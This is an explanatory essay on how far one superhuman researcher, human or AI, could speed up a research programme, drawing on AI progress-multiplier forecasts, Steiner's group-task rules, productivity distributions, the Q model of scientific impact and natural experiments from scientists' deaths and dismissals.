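# How much can one superhuman researcher speed up a research programme, and when do the most capable individuals dominate a field?

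## What does it mean for one researcher to speed up a research programme?

Some researchers contribute far more to their fields than others, and people who study science have long disagreed about how much the pace of discovery depends on those few. Some think a field moves as fast as its best researchers can take it. Others think discoveries arrive once the knowledge and tools for them are in place, and that it matters little who makes them first. The disagreement now matters in practice because several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do research better than any human, and forecasting the effects of such systems requires some view of how much one better researcher adds.

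A research programme is a body of work with a common aim, such as a laboratory's search for a vaccine, a company's effort to improve its AI models, or a whole field like number theory. A superhuman researcher is a person or AI system that does research clearly better than the best living human in the field. The speed-up factor is how many times faster a programme progresses with a given change than without it, so a factor of 2 means the programme makes two years' worth of progress every year.

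AI forecasters call this speed-up the progress multiplier. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define the multiplier as 5 if a company would need five weeks without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares progress with the past instead. By its definition, progress has tripled in speed when the amount that took a year between 2018 and 2024 happens every four months. The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a field's problems have become harder, so that people working without AI now progress at half their old rate. An AI system that triples that rate gives a factor of 3 by the first definition and 1.5 by METR's.

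The size of a speed-up also depends on how progress is measured. METR measures progress in "effective compute", which is roughly how much more computing power older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. That measure rises when a company buys more computers, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland hold computing power roughly constant and consider only better algorithms.

The time saved by a speed-up depends on how long it lasts. A programme that runs at a speed-up factor of *s* for *T* years makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in *s* × *T* years, which puts it (*s* − 1) × *T* years ahead. For example, a programme gains one year by running at a factor of 1.04 for 25 years, and nine years by running at a factor of 10 for one year.

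### Credit and delay

A person's counterfactual contribution is what would have been missing or delayed without them. It can be close to nothing even for someone credited with a great invention. Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* recounts that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patents on telephone technology on the same day. Bell has the credit, but without him the telephone would presumably have arrived at about the same time.

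The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were typical. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He had gone further in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people would make them independently, and that the ones only one person made are the exceptions that need explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's arguments for this was that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which suggests they know someone else is close behind, and that a discovery with a single name on it may be one where the rivals gave up after losing. Brooke's example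 is Charles Darwin, whom Alfred Russel Wallace very nearly beat.

The argument is good evidence about problems that people race to solve, but weaker evidence about problems that nobody else had thought to pose. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched over 40 million journal articles for multiples by finding papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, and their results supported Merton's view. But their method finds substitutes, and a substitute that would have arrived next month implies a much smaller speed-up than one that would have taken another twenty years. Merton also left room for exceptional people. In a remark that Edge quotes, he called the genius an efficient source of insight rather than a unique one, and a speed-up factor measures that efficiency.

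In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a discovery as an act that moves information from a later time to an earlier one. *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes and defends the passage. On this view, a discovery's value is the value of having the information sooner, which may be much less than the value of the information itself. Someone who solves a famous problem a year before anyone else would have has shown great skill but may have changed little. The year matters if people use the solution at once, or if important and urgent work builds on it.

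The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices, was roughly a century old when Google used it in its early method of ranking web pages. A commenter under Haggstrom's post argued that Google would have lost nothing if mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, but that a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. So a researcher can bring one result forward by decades without speeding up the wider programme, if no other work needs that result in the meantime. It is also very hard to predict which results other work will need.

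Counterfactual contributions do not add up across people, either. Haggstrom describes two groups of mathematicians who announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. He supposes that the groups worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that the proof would have taken ten more years if neither group had worked on it. Removing one group would then cause no delay, so each group's counterfactual contribution is zero, even though together they brought the proof forward by ten years. If two people were instead both indispensable to the result, removing either one would delay it by the full ten years, and their contributions would add up to twenty. The speed-up factor avoids this problem because it compares the whole programme with and without a change, which doesn't require dividing the gain among individuals.

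### Better, faster or more numerous

A researcher, or a system that does research, can surpass humans in more than one way. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes his three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The summary compares these to the ways a baker might be better than others, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

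In research, the corresponding advantages are higher serial speed, many copies, and better judgement. Serial speed is how fast one researcher thinks and works through steps that must follow one another. On some tasks, it helps more than adding researchers. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Copies help when the work can be done in parallel, but they have to spend time communicating. Better judgement is a separate advantage, because a thousand competent chemists may miss what one outstanding chemist would see.

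An AI researcher may well have all of these advantages together. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a description of powerful AI that is more skilled than the most capable humans, runs as millions of instances, and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland also combine these advantages, but their labels can mislead. Their "superhuman AI researcher" is as skilled as the best human researcher, works 30 times faster, and comes in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, so its judgement is not superhuman by the definition above. They reserve "superintelligent AI researcher" for a system vastly better than the best human. On a logarithmic scale, its lead over the best researcher in a company is twice that person's lead over the median one. If the best researcher were worth 4 median researchers, the system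 would be worth 16 of the best.

A forecast that gives one number for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher mixes the effect of better judgement with the effects of speed and the number of copies. "A single superhuman researcher" therefore has to mean, at first, one copy that thinks at human speed and has better judgement than anyone else.

A large part of that judgement is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. It is measured by progress per experiment. If two chemists each run a hundred experiments with the same equipment and one learns three times as much, that chemist has three times the taste by this measure, regardless of which chemist has better manual skills.

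### How individual abilities combine

How much one better researcher adds depends on the combining rule, the way individual abilities together produce collective progress. In the classic treatment, *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966), the psychologist Ivan Steiner separated what a group can accomplish from what it does accomplish, and complained that researchers had often confused the two. What a group can accomplish depends heavily on its task, and OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Group Performance* gives everyday examples.

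Steiner called tasks like tug of war additive, because the group's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Every extra person helps, and an exceptionally strong person helps in proportion to their share of the total pull.

For a disjunctive task, the group does as well as its best member. The textbook's example is a puzzle in which a man buys a horse for $50, sells it for $60, buys it back for $70 and sells it again for $80. The group has to work out whether he made money (he made $20). Once one member has solved it, the group has the answer, however badly the others did.

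In conjunctive tasks, by contrast, the group does only as well as its weakest member. Hikers who stay together climb at the pace of the slowest, and an assembly line moves no faster than its slowest worker.

Economists use the same rules under other names. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually treated the amount of a public good, something a whole community shares, as the sum of what individuals provide. It can also be the smallest individual amount (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot).

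The best-member rule holds only if the group can recognise its best member, according to the University of Oregon's *Task performance* notes. This condition matters a great deal for research. Recognition can fail even on a simple arithmetic problem. In one experiment with the horse puzzle, only 80% of the groups in which someone raised the correct answer adopted it.

The blog Experimental History argues that science follows the best-member rule. It contrasts weak-link problems such as food safety, where the worst item determines the outcome, with strong-link problems such as music, where listeners play the best and ignore the rest. It groups science with music because good theories survive and bad ones, like phlogiston, disappear. The argument is plausible about which theories survive in the end, but weaker about speed. The blog concedes that bad ideas can use up resources and that sorting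 them out can take longer than a human lifetime. A reader's reply adds that much research answers small practical questions, such as how well a common drug works, where the average quality of studies matters a good deal.

In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, Wei makes a similar claim about careers. An AI researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed with one seminal work every few years, whereas a football defender can lose a match with one mistake. This explains how one person's projects add up to a reputation but leaves open how a thousand people's work adds up to progress. Real teams combine their members' work in different ways.

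### An invented laboratory

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people who each contribute 1 unit of progress a year. Its best member could contribute 4 units, and a newcomer could contribute 40.

| Combining rule | Before | After | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all members | 1,000 | 1,040 | about 1.04 |
| Best member's judgement directs everyone | 4 per person | 40 per person | about 10 |
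| Weakest step decides | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The newcomer is the same person in every row, ten times as able as the best colleague. Under the sum rule, the laboratory would need 25 such people to double its speed. If the best judgement directs everyone, one such person makes the laboratory ten times as fast, because all 1,000 people work on better-chosen problems. If the slowest step sets the pace, the newcomer does not change the laboratory's speed.

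Group size matters only under the sum rule. In a laboratory of ten people, the same newcomer would raise the total from 10 to 50, a factor of 5. Under the best-member rule, the factor depends on how much better the newcomer is than the next-best person. If the laboratory had already employed someone worth 35 units, the factor would fall from 10 to about 1.14. The factor of 10 also assumes that the laboratory was already following its best member. If everyone had been following their own judgement at 1 unit each, putting the newcomer in charge would give a factor of 40, but the laboratory could already have gained a factor of 4 by following its best existing member.

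Under the sum rule, a single researcher can matter more when contributions are very unequal. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few cases are so large that they make up much of the total. For example, one hugely successful start-up investment can pay for all the failed ones. If one researcher produced as much as everyone else in the field combined, adding that person would double the field's output under the sum rule.

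### Which facts decide the rule

The first question about a field is whether its work can be divided. OpenTextBC contrasts painting a house, where each person can take a wall, with moving a piano, which everyone must do together. Research that consists of many separate measurements is like painting and tends towards the sum rule. A single proof that one person must hold in their head is more like the horse puzzle.

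A researcher's effect also depends on whether colleagues can recognise the best answer. Mathematicians can check a proof, so others can quickly use one person's result. A choice of research direction is harder to check, because the evidence that it was right may take years to arrive, and until then a superb choice can look eccentric. This is a problem for the newcomer in the example, whose tenfold effect depends on about 999 people accepting directions they could not have thought of themselves. Authority can substitute for colleagues' recognition if the people who assign staff and equipment trust the newcomer enough.

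Some steps in a research programme are essential. In a drug programme, for example, an excellent molecule does not reach patients until somebody has manufactured it and completed the trials. Hirshleifer observed that the weakest-link rule tends to arise where each participant has, in effect, a veto over the total. If the newcomer can take over the weakest step, the pace rises, but only to that of the next-weakest.

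A bottleneck is a part of the work that nobody can speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, suppose that AI systems make writing code about 100 times faster. They guess that AI research as a whole would then go only about 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the strength of bottlenecks as one of the main factors in how much AI can accelerate a field, along with the share of research tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

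Most programmes contain work of every kind. A laboratory may rely on its best member's judgement to choose a direction, collect data at a rate that depends on how many people it has, and then wait for one overbooked instrument. The newcomer's factor of 10 applies to the choice of direction, so how much it speeds up the whole programme depends on how much of the delay came from poor choices of direction.

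## How much more do the best researchers produce than typical ones?

Publications are the easiest research output to count, and people have counted them for a century. In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka looked at how many papers individual chemists had written. He found that the number of chemists with *n* papers was proportional to 1/*n*², according to *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals* (Delabays and Tyloo, 2022). For every 100 chemists with one paper, there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

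The historian Derek de Solla Price later proposed a square-root law, under which half of a field's papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. The productive group would therefore be a smaller share of a larger field, falling from 10 of 100 authors (10%) to 100 of 10,000 (1%).

The table applies Lotka's law to a field of 10,000 authors.

| Papers per author | Number of authors | Papers they wrote altogether |
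|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,080 | 6,100 |
| 2 to 9 | 3,280 | 11,100 |
| 10 to 99 | 580 | 14,300 |
| 100 or more | 60 | 25,000 |

The top 100 authors in this field write about half of the papers, consistent with Price's law. But that share depends on a few authors writing impossibly many papers, with the most prolific writing about 6,000. If nobody could write more than 300, the top 100 would write only about 28% of the total.

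Real data have this kind of limit. Delabays and Tyloo counted papers per author in 14 journals, including *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and fitted a power law to each, which is Lotka's formula with the exponent free to differ from 2. They then generated 5,000 artificial data sets from each fitted formula to see how far data that really followed it would stray. The real counts strayed too far in all 14 journals, and most journals had fewer extremely prolific authors than the formula implied. The fitted exponents ran from about 1.5 to 2.8, so Lotka's law is a fair rough description of most authors and a poor one of the very top. (These are counts within single journals, whereas Lotka's law concerns everything a person publishes.)

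Price's law is less accurate. Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2010) divided the credit for each paper equally among its co-authors in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time and discipline*. Daniel and Todd (2021) used these results in *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on unequal performance. They calculated that, among authors with at least one full paper's worth of credit in *Nature*, the top 1% had 14% of the credit. There were roughly 10,000 such authors, so Price's law would have given the top 1% about half.

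### Why modest advantages multiply

Even without Price's law, the differences are large. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they run a mile or talk.

Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several different abilities, and that a person's output depends on the result of multiplying these abilities together. He listed eight, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, writing it up well and persisting through revisions. Moderate advantages in each can therefore produce a large difference in output. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would produce 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as much.

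Multiplication also explains the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the logarithm of output is normally distributed, output has a lognormal distribution, in which most people produce relatively little and a few produce far more.

For example, suppose the eight skills vary independently, and that a person who beats 84% of colleagues at a skill is 50% better at it than the median. About one researcher in 430 would then produce 25 times as much as the median researcher. Only about one in 2.5 million would beat 84% of colleagues at all eight skills, so nearly all very productive people would be far better than the median at a few skills and fairly ordinary at some others.

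In Shockley's account, a researcher's output is the product of several skills, so someone who completely lacks one of them produces nothing. Zener (1968) described a typical laboratory in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers. This fits Shockley's account, although people may also publish nothing because their job doesn't require it.

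We can't tell from the shape of the distribution which skills matter, or how many. Zener (1970) matched Shockley's data very well with three factors, which he called curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. But he acknowledged that Shockley's samples were too small to distinguish Zener's formula from a lognormal or a power law. Researchers also still disagree about how performance is distributed in other kinds of work. In *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) argued that earlier researchers had not justified their claim that job performance follows a power law.

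The difference between Lotka's law and a lognormal distribution matters most for the most productive researchers. Under Lotka's law, someone ten times as rare produces about ten times as much. Under a lognormal, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies output by less than that, and by a smaller factor each time.

### Separating the scientist from the luck

Shockley counted papers, which differ enormously in importance. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues instead asked how much of a paper's success comes from its author and how much from luck. From 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, they selected 2,887 with careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and at least one paper every five years. They measured each paper's impact by how many times other papers cited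 it in the ten years after publication.

Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the timing of the biggest successes looked the same. Scientists tend to have their greatest success in early or mid-career because they publish more papers then.

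Researchers' success seems to depend on more than luck and how many papers they write. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which every paper, whoever wrote it, drew its citations from the same distribution. The model did not reproduce how the citations of a person's best paper rose with the number of papers they wrote, or how those citations related to the success of that person's other papers.

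The researchers then gave each scientist a personal factor, *Q*, and modelled the impact of a paper as

impact = *Q* × *p*

where *p* is the luck of that particular paper. Everyone draws *p* from the same distribution, while *Q* stays constant through a career. To estimate *Q*, they averaged the logarithms of a person's citation counts, subtracted the average logarithm of *p* and converted the result back from logarithms. One famous paper therefore has little effect on the estimate, and a high *Q* requires many successful papers.

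In the fitted model, the logarithm of luck has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of *Q* a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between single papers on the logarithmic scale. Much of this luck cancels out over a career. Averaged over 50 papers, the logarithm of luck has a variance of only about 0.02, less than a tenth of the variance in the logarithm of *Q*. So although it is very hard to predict which paper will succeed, it is much easier to predict whose papers will do well on average.

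Daniel and Todd used the model to calculate how far people at the top of each distribution are above the median.

| Quantity, as a multiple of the median | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal factor *Q* | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Number of papers in a career | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Luck of a single paper | 9.4 | 20 | 36 |
| Citations over a career | 7.5 | 14 | 25 |

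By this measure, even the top physicist in 10,000 gets only 5.5 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist with equal luck. Career totals differ more because some people combine a high *Q* with many papers and good luck.

Sinatra and colleagues have fairly strong evidence that *Q* describes something lasting. They compared estimates of *Q* from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the estimate changed no more than it would have if their papers were shuffled into random order. *Q* also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations did, and the number of papers was the worst guide. But *Q* may not be perfectly constant. Daniel and Todd point to later work that found "hot streaks", short periods in which a scientist's papers do unusually well.

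"Luck" has a narrow meaning in this model, which assumes that everyone draws *p* from the same distribution. A physicist who consistently chooses more promising problems than another therefore has a higher *Q*, not better luck. *Q* may also include advantages that have nothing to do with ability. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra said that *Q* "is not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but of how the scientific community perceives their output. Institution, location and gender could all affect it.

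The sample also leaves out people who quit early. If many of them had a low *Q*, the full range among people who start research careers is wider than the table shows.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Measuring ability before a career starts helps avoid the influence of jobs and reputation. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) did this using the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school pupils solve six new problems for up to 42 points. They traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015.

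After adjusting for country and year, they found that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The average score was 16. If these percentages hold across the whole range, someone with a perfect score would produce about twice as many publications as the average participant and receive about three times as many citations. Even the average participant had already won a place on a national team. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones.

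Part of this effect reflects who becomes a mathematician. Only about 22% of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and people who chose other careers count as having published little or no mathematics. A higher score may have encouraged some people to stay in the subject.

Agarwal and Gaule therefore also compared people who all had mathematics doctorates. Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. This gap was much larger than the gap in ordinary publications, which suggests that exceptional ability matters most for exceptional results. The figure is imprecise because only about ten people in the whole Olympiad sample won a Fields Medal. The Fields Medal also goes only to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which may favour people who developed early.

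A newer study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), used a wider set of prizes, covering 2,125 winners of 126 scientific awards between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 gold medallists from the mathematics Olympiad had won such an award, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison.

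The chemistry Olympiad had produced only one prizewinner and the biology Olympiad none. The biology contest began only in 1990, so its participants have had less time to win prizes, but the chemistry contest began in 1968. Talent for solving contest problems may matter more in mathematics than in laboratory science.

These studies show that differences in measured ability still predict output among people who are all far above average. They don't show how much of that ability is innate, since Agarwal and Gaule count the effects of practice as talent too. They also don't show that ability alone is enough, since participants from low-income countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same score. The publication gap is about as large as the one associated with a 13-point difference in contest score.

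### How success and chance create inequality

Output can also become unequal because success brings further success. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (Mingers and Leydesdorff, 2015) traces this idea to Merton, who called it the Matthew effect, and to Price, who called it cumulative advantage. An early success can win a scientist a better job, more money and stronger students, which help them produce the next success. Two equally able scientists can then produce very different amounts because one had better luck at the start.

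Delabays and Tyloo showed that such a process, combined with careers of limited length, produces the kind of distribution they found in journals. Petersen and colleagues looked for the effect in the time between an author's successive papers in a leading journal, and reported finding it. The waits should get shorter if each paper makes the next one easier. But they would also get shorter if authors improved with practice, so this evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

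Citation counts have problems too, partly because they depend on the database. Mingers and Leydesdorff describe a researcher with 109 publications who averaged 31.5 citations per paper in Google Scholar but 12.3 in Web of Science, which covered fewer than half of those publications. Counts also depend on the field, because biomedical papers cite far more than mathematical ones. And a single paper can add thousands of citations to each author's record, as the paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson did for its 2,932 authors. The *Q* study avoids some of these problems by staying mostly within physics and checking its results with credit divided among co-authors.

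Chance alone might produce the whole pattern. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, built a model in which all scientists have the same ability, but each citation makes a paper more likely to receive another. In a simple version, an uncited paper has a 1 in 2 chance of never being cited, a paper with one citation has a 1 in 3 chance of never receiving another, a paper with two has a 1 in 4 chance, and so on. One paper in ten will then reach at least 9 citations and one in a hundred at least 99, even though all the papers are equally good.

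Klebanov and Kuvaeva's model shows that a heavy tail in citation counts is not enough to prove differences in ability, but it does not rule them out. Their conclusion that citation counts are useless for judging scientific quality therefore goes too far. In the physics data, a scientist's early papers predict how well the later ones did, which would not happen if chance worked separately on each paper.

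The Matthew effect is harder to rule out because advantages can stay with a person. But if growing fame greatly increased the citations each paper received, a scientist's later papers should be cited more than the earlier ones, and Sinatra and colleagues found no such rise once they allowed for the number of papers. Productivity did rise, nearly tripling over the careers of the physicists with the most successful papers. So cumulative advantage may increase the number of papers people publish more than the citations each paper receives. An advantage present from the start, such as a place at a famous university, could still raise *Q* throughout a career.

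The Olympiad results are separate evidence that ability matters, because scientific reputation cannot have affected scores earned at school. A medal may still have helped medallists get into better universities, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether success in the contest itself causes later success. Overall, the evidence supports real and lasting differences between researchers, but smaller ones than the raw totals suggest.

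### How much the top few contribute

In their review, Daniel and Todd compared how much of the total comes from the top 1% of people in different kinds of work.

| Kind of output | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Work done by mail carriers and similar workers | 3.0% |
| Work done by cooks and similar workers | 3.7% |
| Papers by physicists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Citations to those physicists | 7.2% |
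| Founders' equity in start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator | over 80% |

The top 1% contribute almost the same share in the distribution of papers as in the distribution of cooks' output, although only the first is heavy-tailed by the usual mathematical definition. Daniel and Todd therefore recommend asking how heavy a tail is, not just whether it is heavy. They also separate past performance from the performance someone could have predicted, which is usually less unequal because nobody can predict luck. Todd concludes in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) that differences between people are important and often underappreciated, but also often oversold.

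If citations measured progress and a field followed the sum rule, these figures would mean that one person could hardly dominate it. In a group of 1,000 physicists like those in the sample, the most-cited would have about 1.3% of the group's citations, so adding another such physicist would speed up the field by roughly 1%. To have a much larger effect, that person would have to improve other people's work or solve problems that the others could not solve at all, and citation totals are a poor measure of both.

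### Superhuman ability and counterfactual output

All of these measurements come from humans, so they contain no direct evidence about a researcher better than any of them. The formulas can still be extended to such a researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superintelligent researcher has twice the best human's lead over the median on a logarithmic scale. If the best human had a *Q* of 4.1 times the median, the figure for the top physicist in 1,000, the superintelligent researcher's *Q* would be about 17 times the median. No physicist in the table comes near that, even at one in 10,000. Daniel and Todd warn against trusting fitted distributions beyond the observed data, partly because several formulas can fit the same data well and still give different predictions outside its range.

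Shockley's multiplication might continue above the human range. A system 50% better than the best human at all eight skills would then produce about 25 times as much as that person. But some of these skills have limits. Once a paper is clear enough for everyone to follow, better writing adds little, and a researcher who already recognises nearly every worthwhile result can't become 50% better at recognising them. Choosing problems may have much more room for improvement. Olympiad scores can't show whether the multiplication continues, because they stop at 42 points and the contest uses only problems that people have already solved.

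The data also don't measure what a field would have missed or found later without a given researcher. A high *Q* could come from being first to results that others were about to reach, or from finding results that nobody else would have found for decades, and the citation counts could be identical.

The same difficulty affects estimates of lost talent. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that Olympiad participants together would have published about 10% more if those from poorer countries had been as productive as those from rich ones. But they acknowledge that the additional mathematicians might have taken university places and jobs from others. To find out how much a field depends on its best people, researchers need cases in which one of those people suddenly leaves or dies, to see whether others do the missing work.

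## What happens to a field when its best researchers leave, die or arrive?

People who work with outstanding scientists tend to publish a lot, but this may be because outstanding scientists can choose able collaborators. To measure the scientists' influence, economists study sudden deaths, whose timing nobody chooses. If a dead scientist's collaborators then publish less than similar researchers who lost nobody, the death is the likely cause. Economists call such events natural experiments, and have found others in the persecutions and political collapses that pushed many scientists from one country to another.

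### The loss to collaborators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. On average, these "stars" were 57 when they died and had published about 140 papers. They came from a group of 10,349 scientists, about 5% of the profession, who had large grants, many citations, many patents or high honours. A typical star was therefore very good but not unique.

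The researchers followed 5,267 of the stars' coauthors, all faculty at American medical schools. They matched nearly all of them with a scientist whose own star collaborator had not died. The two scientists in each pair had careers of about the same length, and similar records of publishing and of working with their star. To allow for quality, the researchers gave more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

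After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to their matches. Part of the fall was papers they would have written with the star, but when Azoulay and colleagues left out all joint papers, output still fell by about 5.3%. The average star had 47 coauthors, so a 5.3% fall was equivalent to about two and a half of them giving up research, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. As a check, the researchers assigned invented dates of death to the stars who had worked with the matched scientists, and found no fall in output after those dates.

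The drop in the coauthors' output became clear only three or four years after the star's death, and their output did not recover. Grief is a less likely explanation, because its effect would probably have been largest at first and then faded. The researchers suggest that coauthors went on using the star's last ideas for a while, and that some felt the loss only when they next had to apply for a grant.

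What the coauthors had lost is less clear. The average coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them about nine years before the death, and recent collaborators lost hardly more than the others. This suggests that the main loss was not a skill that current projects needed. Influence over funding doesn't seem to explain the loss either, since coauthors of stars who had sat on the grant panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, did no worse than other coauthors. Having worked at the same institution as the star also made no measurable difference.

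The estimates imply that output fell by about 17% among the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% among the rest. The star's scientific standing seems to have mattered too. Output fell by about 11% among coauthors of the most-cited stars and by about 3% among coauthors of the others, whereas the size of the star's grants made little difference. A sample of 112 deaths is barely large enough to establish the differences by topic and by citations. Still, both fit the researchers' explanation that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, although the researchers could not rule out that some stars had helped their coauthors by influencing journal editors.

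### The effect on the field

A field may not suffer when a dead star's collaborators do, because other people may do the missing work or something better. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) therefore followed everyone who published on the dead stars' topics, including people who had never worked with them. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's view that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die.

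They studied 452 stars who died while still active, some suddenly and some after an illness. For each paper that a star published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm from the medical database PubMed to find other papers on similar topics, and treated each set of papers as a "subfield". The subfields were very narrow. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, had twelve, and the one built around his paper on how budding yeast forms spores contained 72 related papers. The researchers compared 3,076 such subfields with 31,142 built in the same way around the papers of stars who were still alive.

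After a star's death, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so the total still rose, by an estimated 5.2%. The data are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about 11%.

All of these counts leave out the star's own papers, so they don't show that subfields produced more papers overall without their stars. If a star had been writing more than about 5% of a subfield's papers, a 5.2% rise in everyone else's output would not have made up for the loss of those papers.

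However, the additional papers were unusually influential. The table shows the change in the number of papers by people who had never collaborated with the star, grouped by how many citations the papers eventually received compared with others published in the same year.

| Eventual citations | Change in number of papers |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
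| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The 38% rise in papers in the top 1% is much clearer, but these papers are rare, so the rise adds only a small number in any one subfield.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer research and on ideas from outside it. Azoulay and colleagues describe many small changes of direction, and the newcomers' papers did not generally overturn the star's work.

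Few of the stars had the means to keep rivals out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to compete with a leading figure. In support of this, papers by non-collaborators in a star's subfield rose by about 13% after the death of a star with an above-average citation total, compared with about 4% after the death of a less-cited star.

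A star's collaborators may also have kept newcomers away. Among the subfields of the most eminent stars, work by outsiders grew by about 14% where few of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, and did not grow where more of them had. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in many other ways.

For science as a whole, the gain is doubtful. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the dead star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The subfields that grew most were those where the star's work had been losing momentum before the death. The deaths of younger stars accounted for most of the effect, so old age alone doesn't explain it. A star who held a subfield back in their last years may still have done it far more good over a whole career, and the researchers think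 the stars' overall contribution was probably positive.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the new Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to their scientific prospects. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study separately how the losses affected doctoral students, established colleagues and whole departments.

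Losing professors badly harmed doctoral students. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) compared mathematics students whose departments had lost professors with those whose departments had not. A fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors, a large but not extreme difference between departments, reduced a student's chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points and the chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 points. In *Science is always best when international collaboration is involved*, an interview published by the University of Munich (LMU), Waldinger explains that young scientists have few other options and depend heavily on having excellent researchers in their own department.

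Established colleagues depended much less on the people who left. Waldinger's 2012 study found no discernible effect on their output, according to an article by Clarivate, a company that sells research data. The American stars' coauthors had a lasting fall in output, but their relationship with the scientists they lost was different. Coauthors have usually shared a problem at some point, whereas members of a department often work on unrelated ones. In the American data, too, sharing a topic with the star mattered more than sharing an institution.

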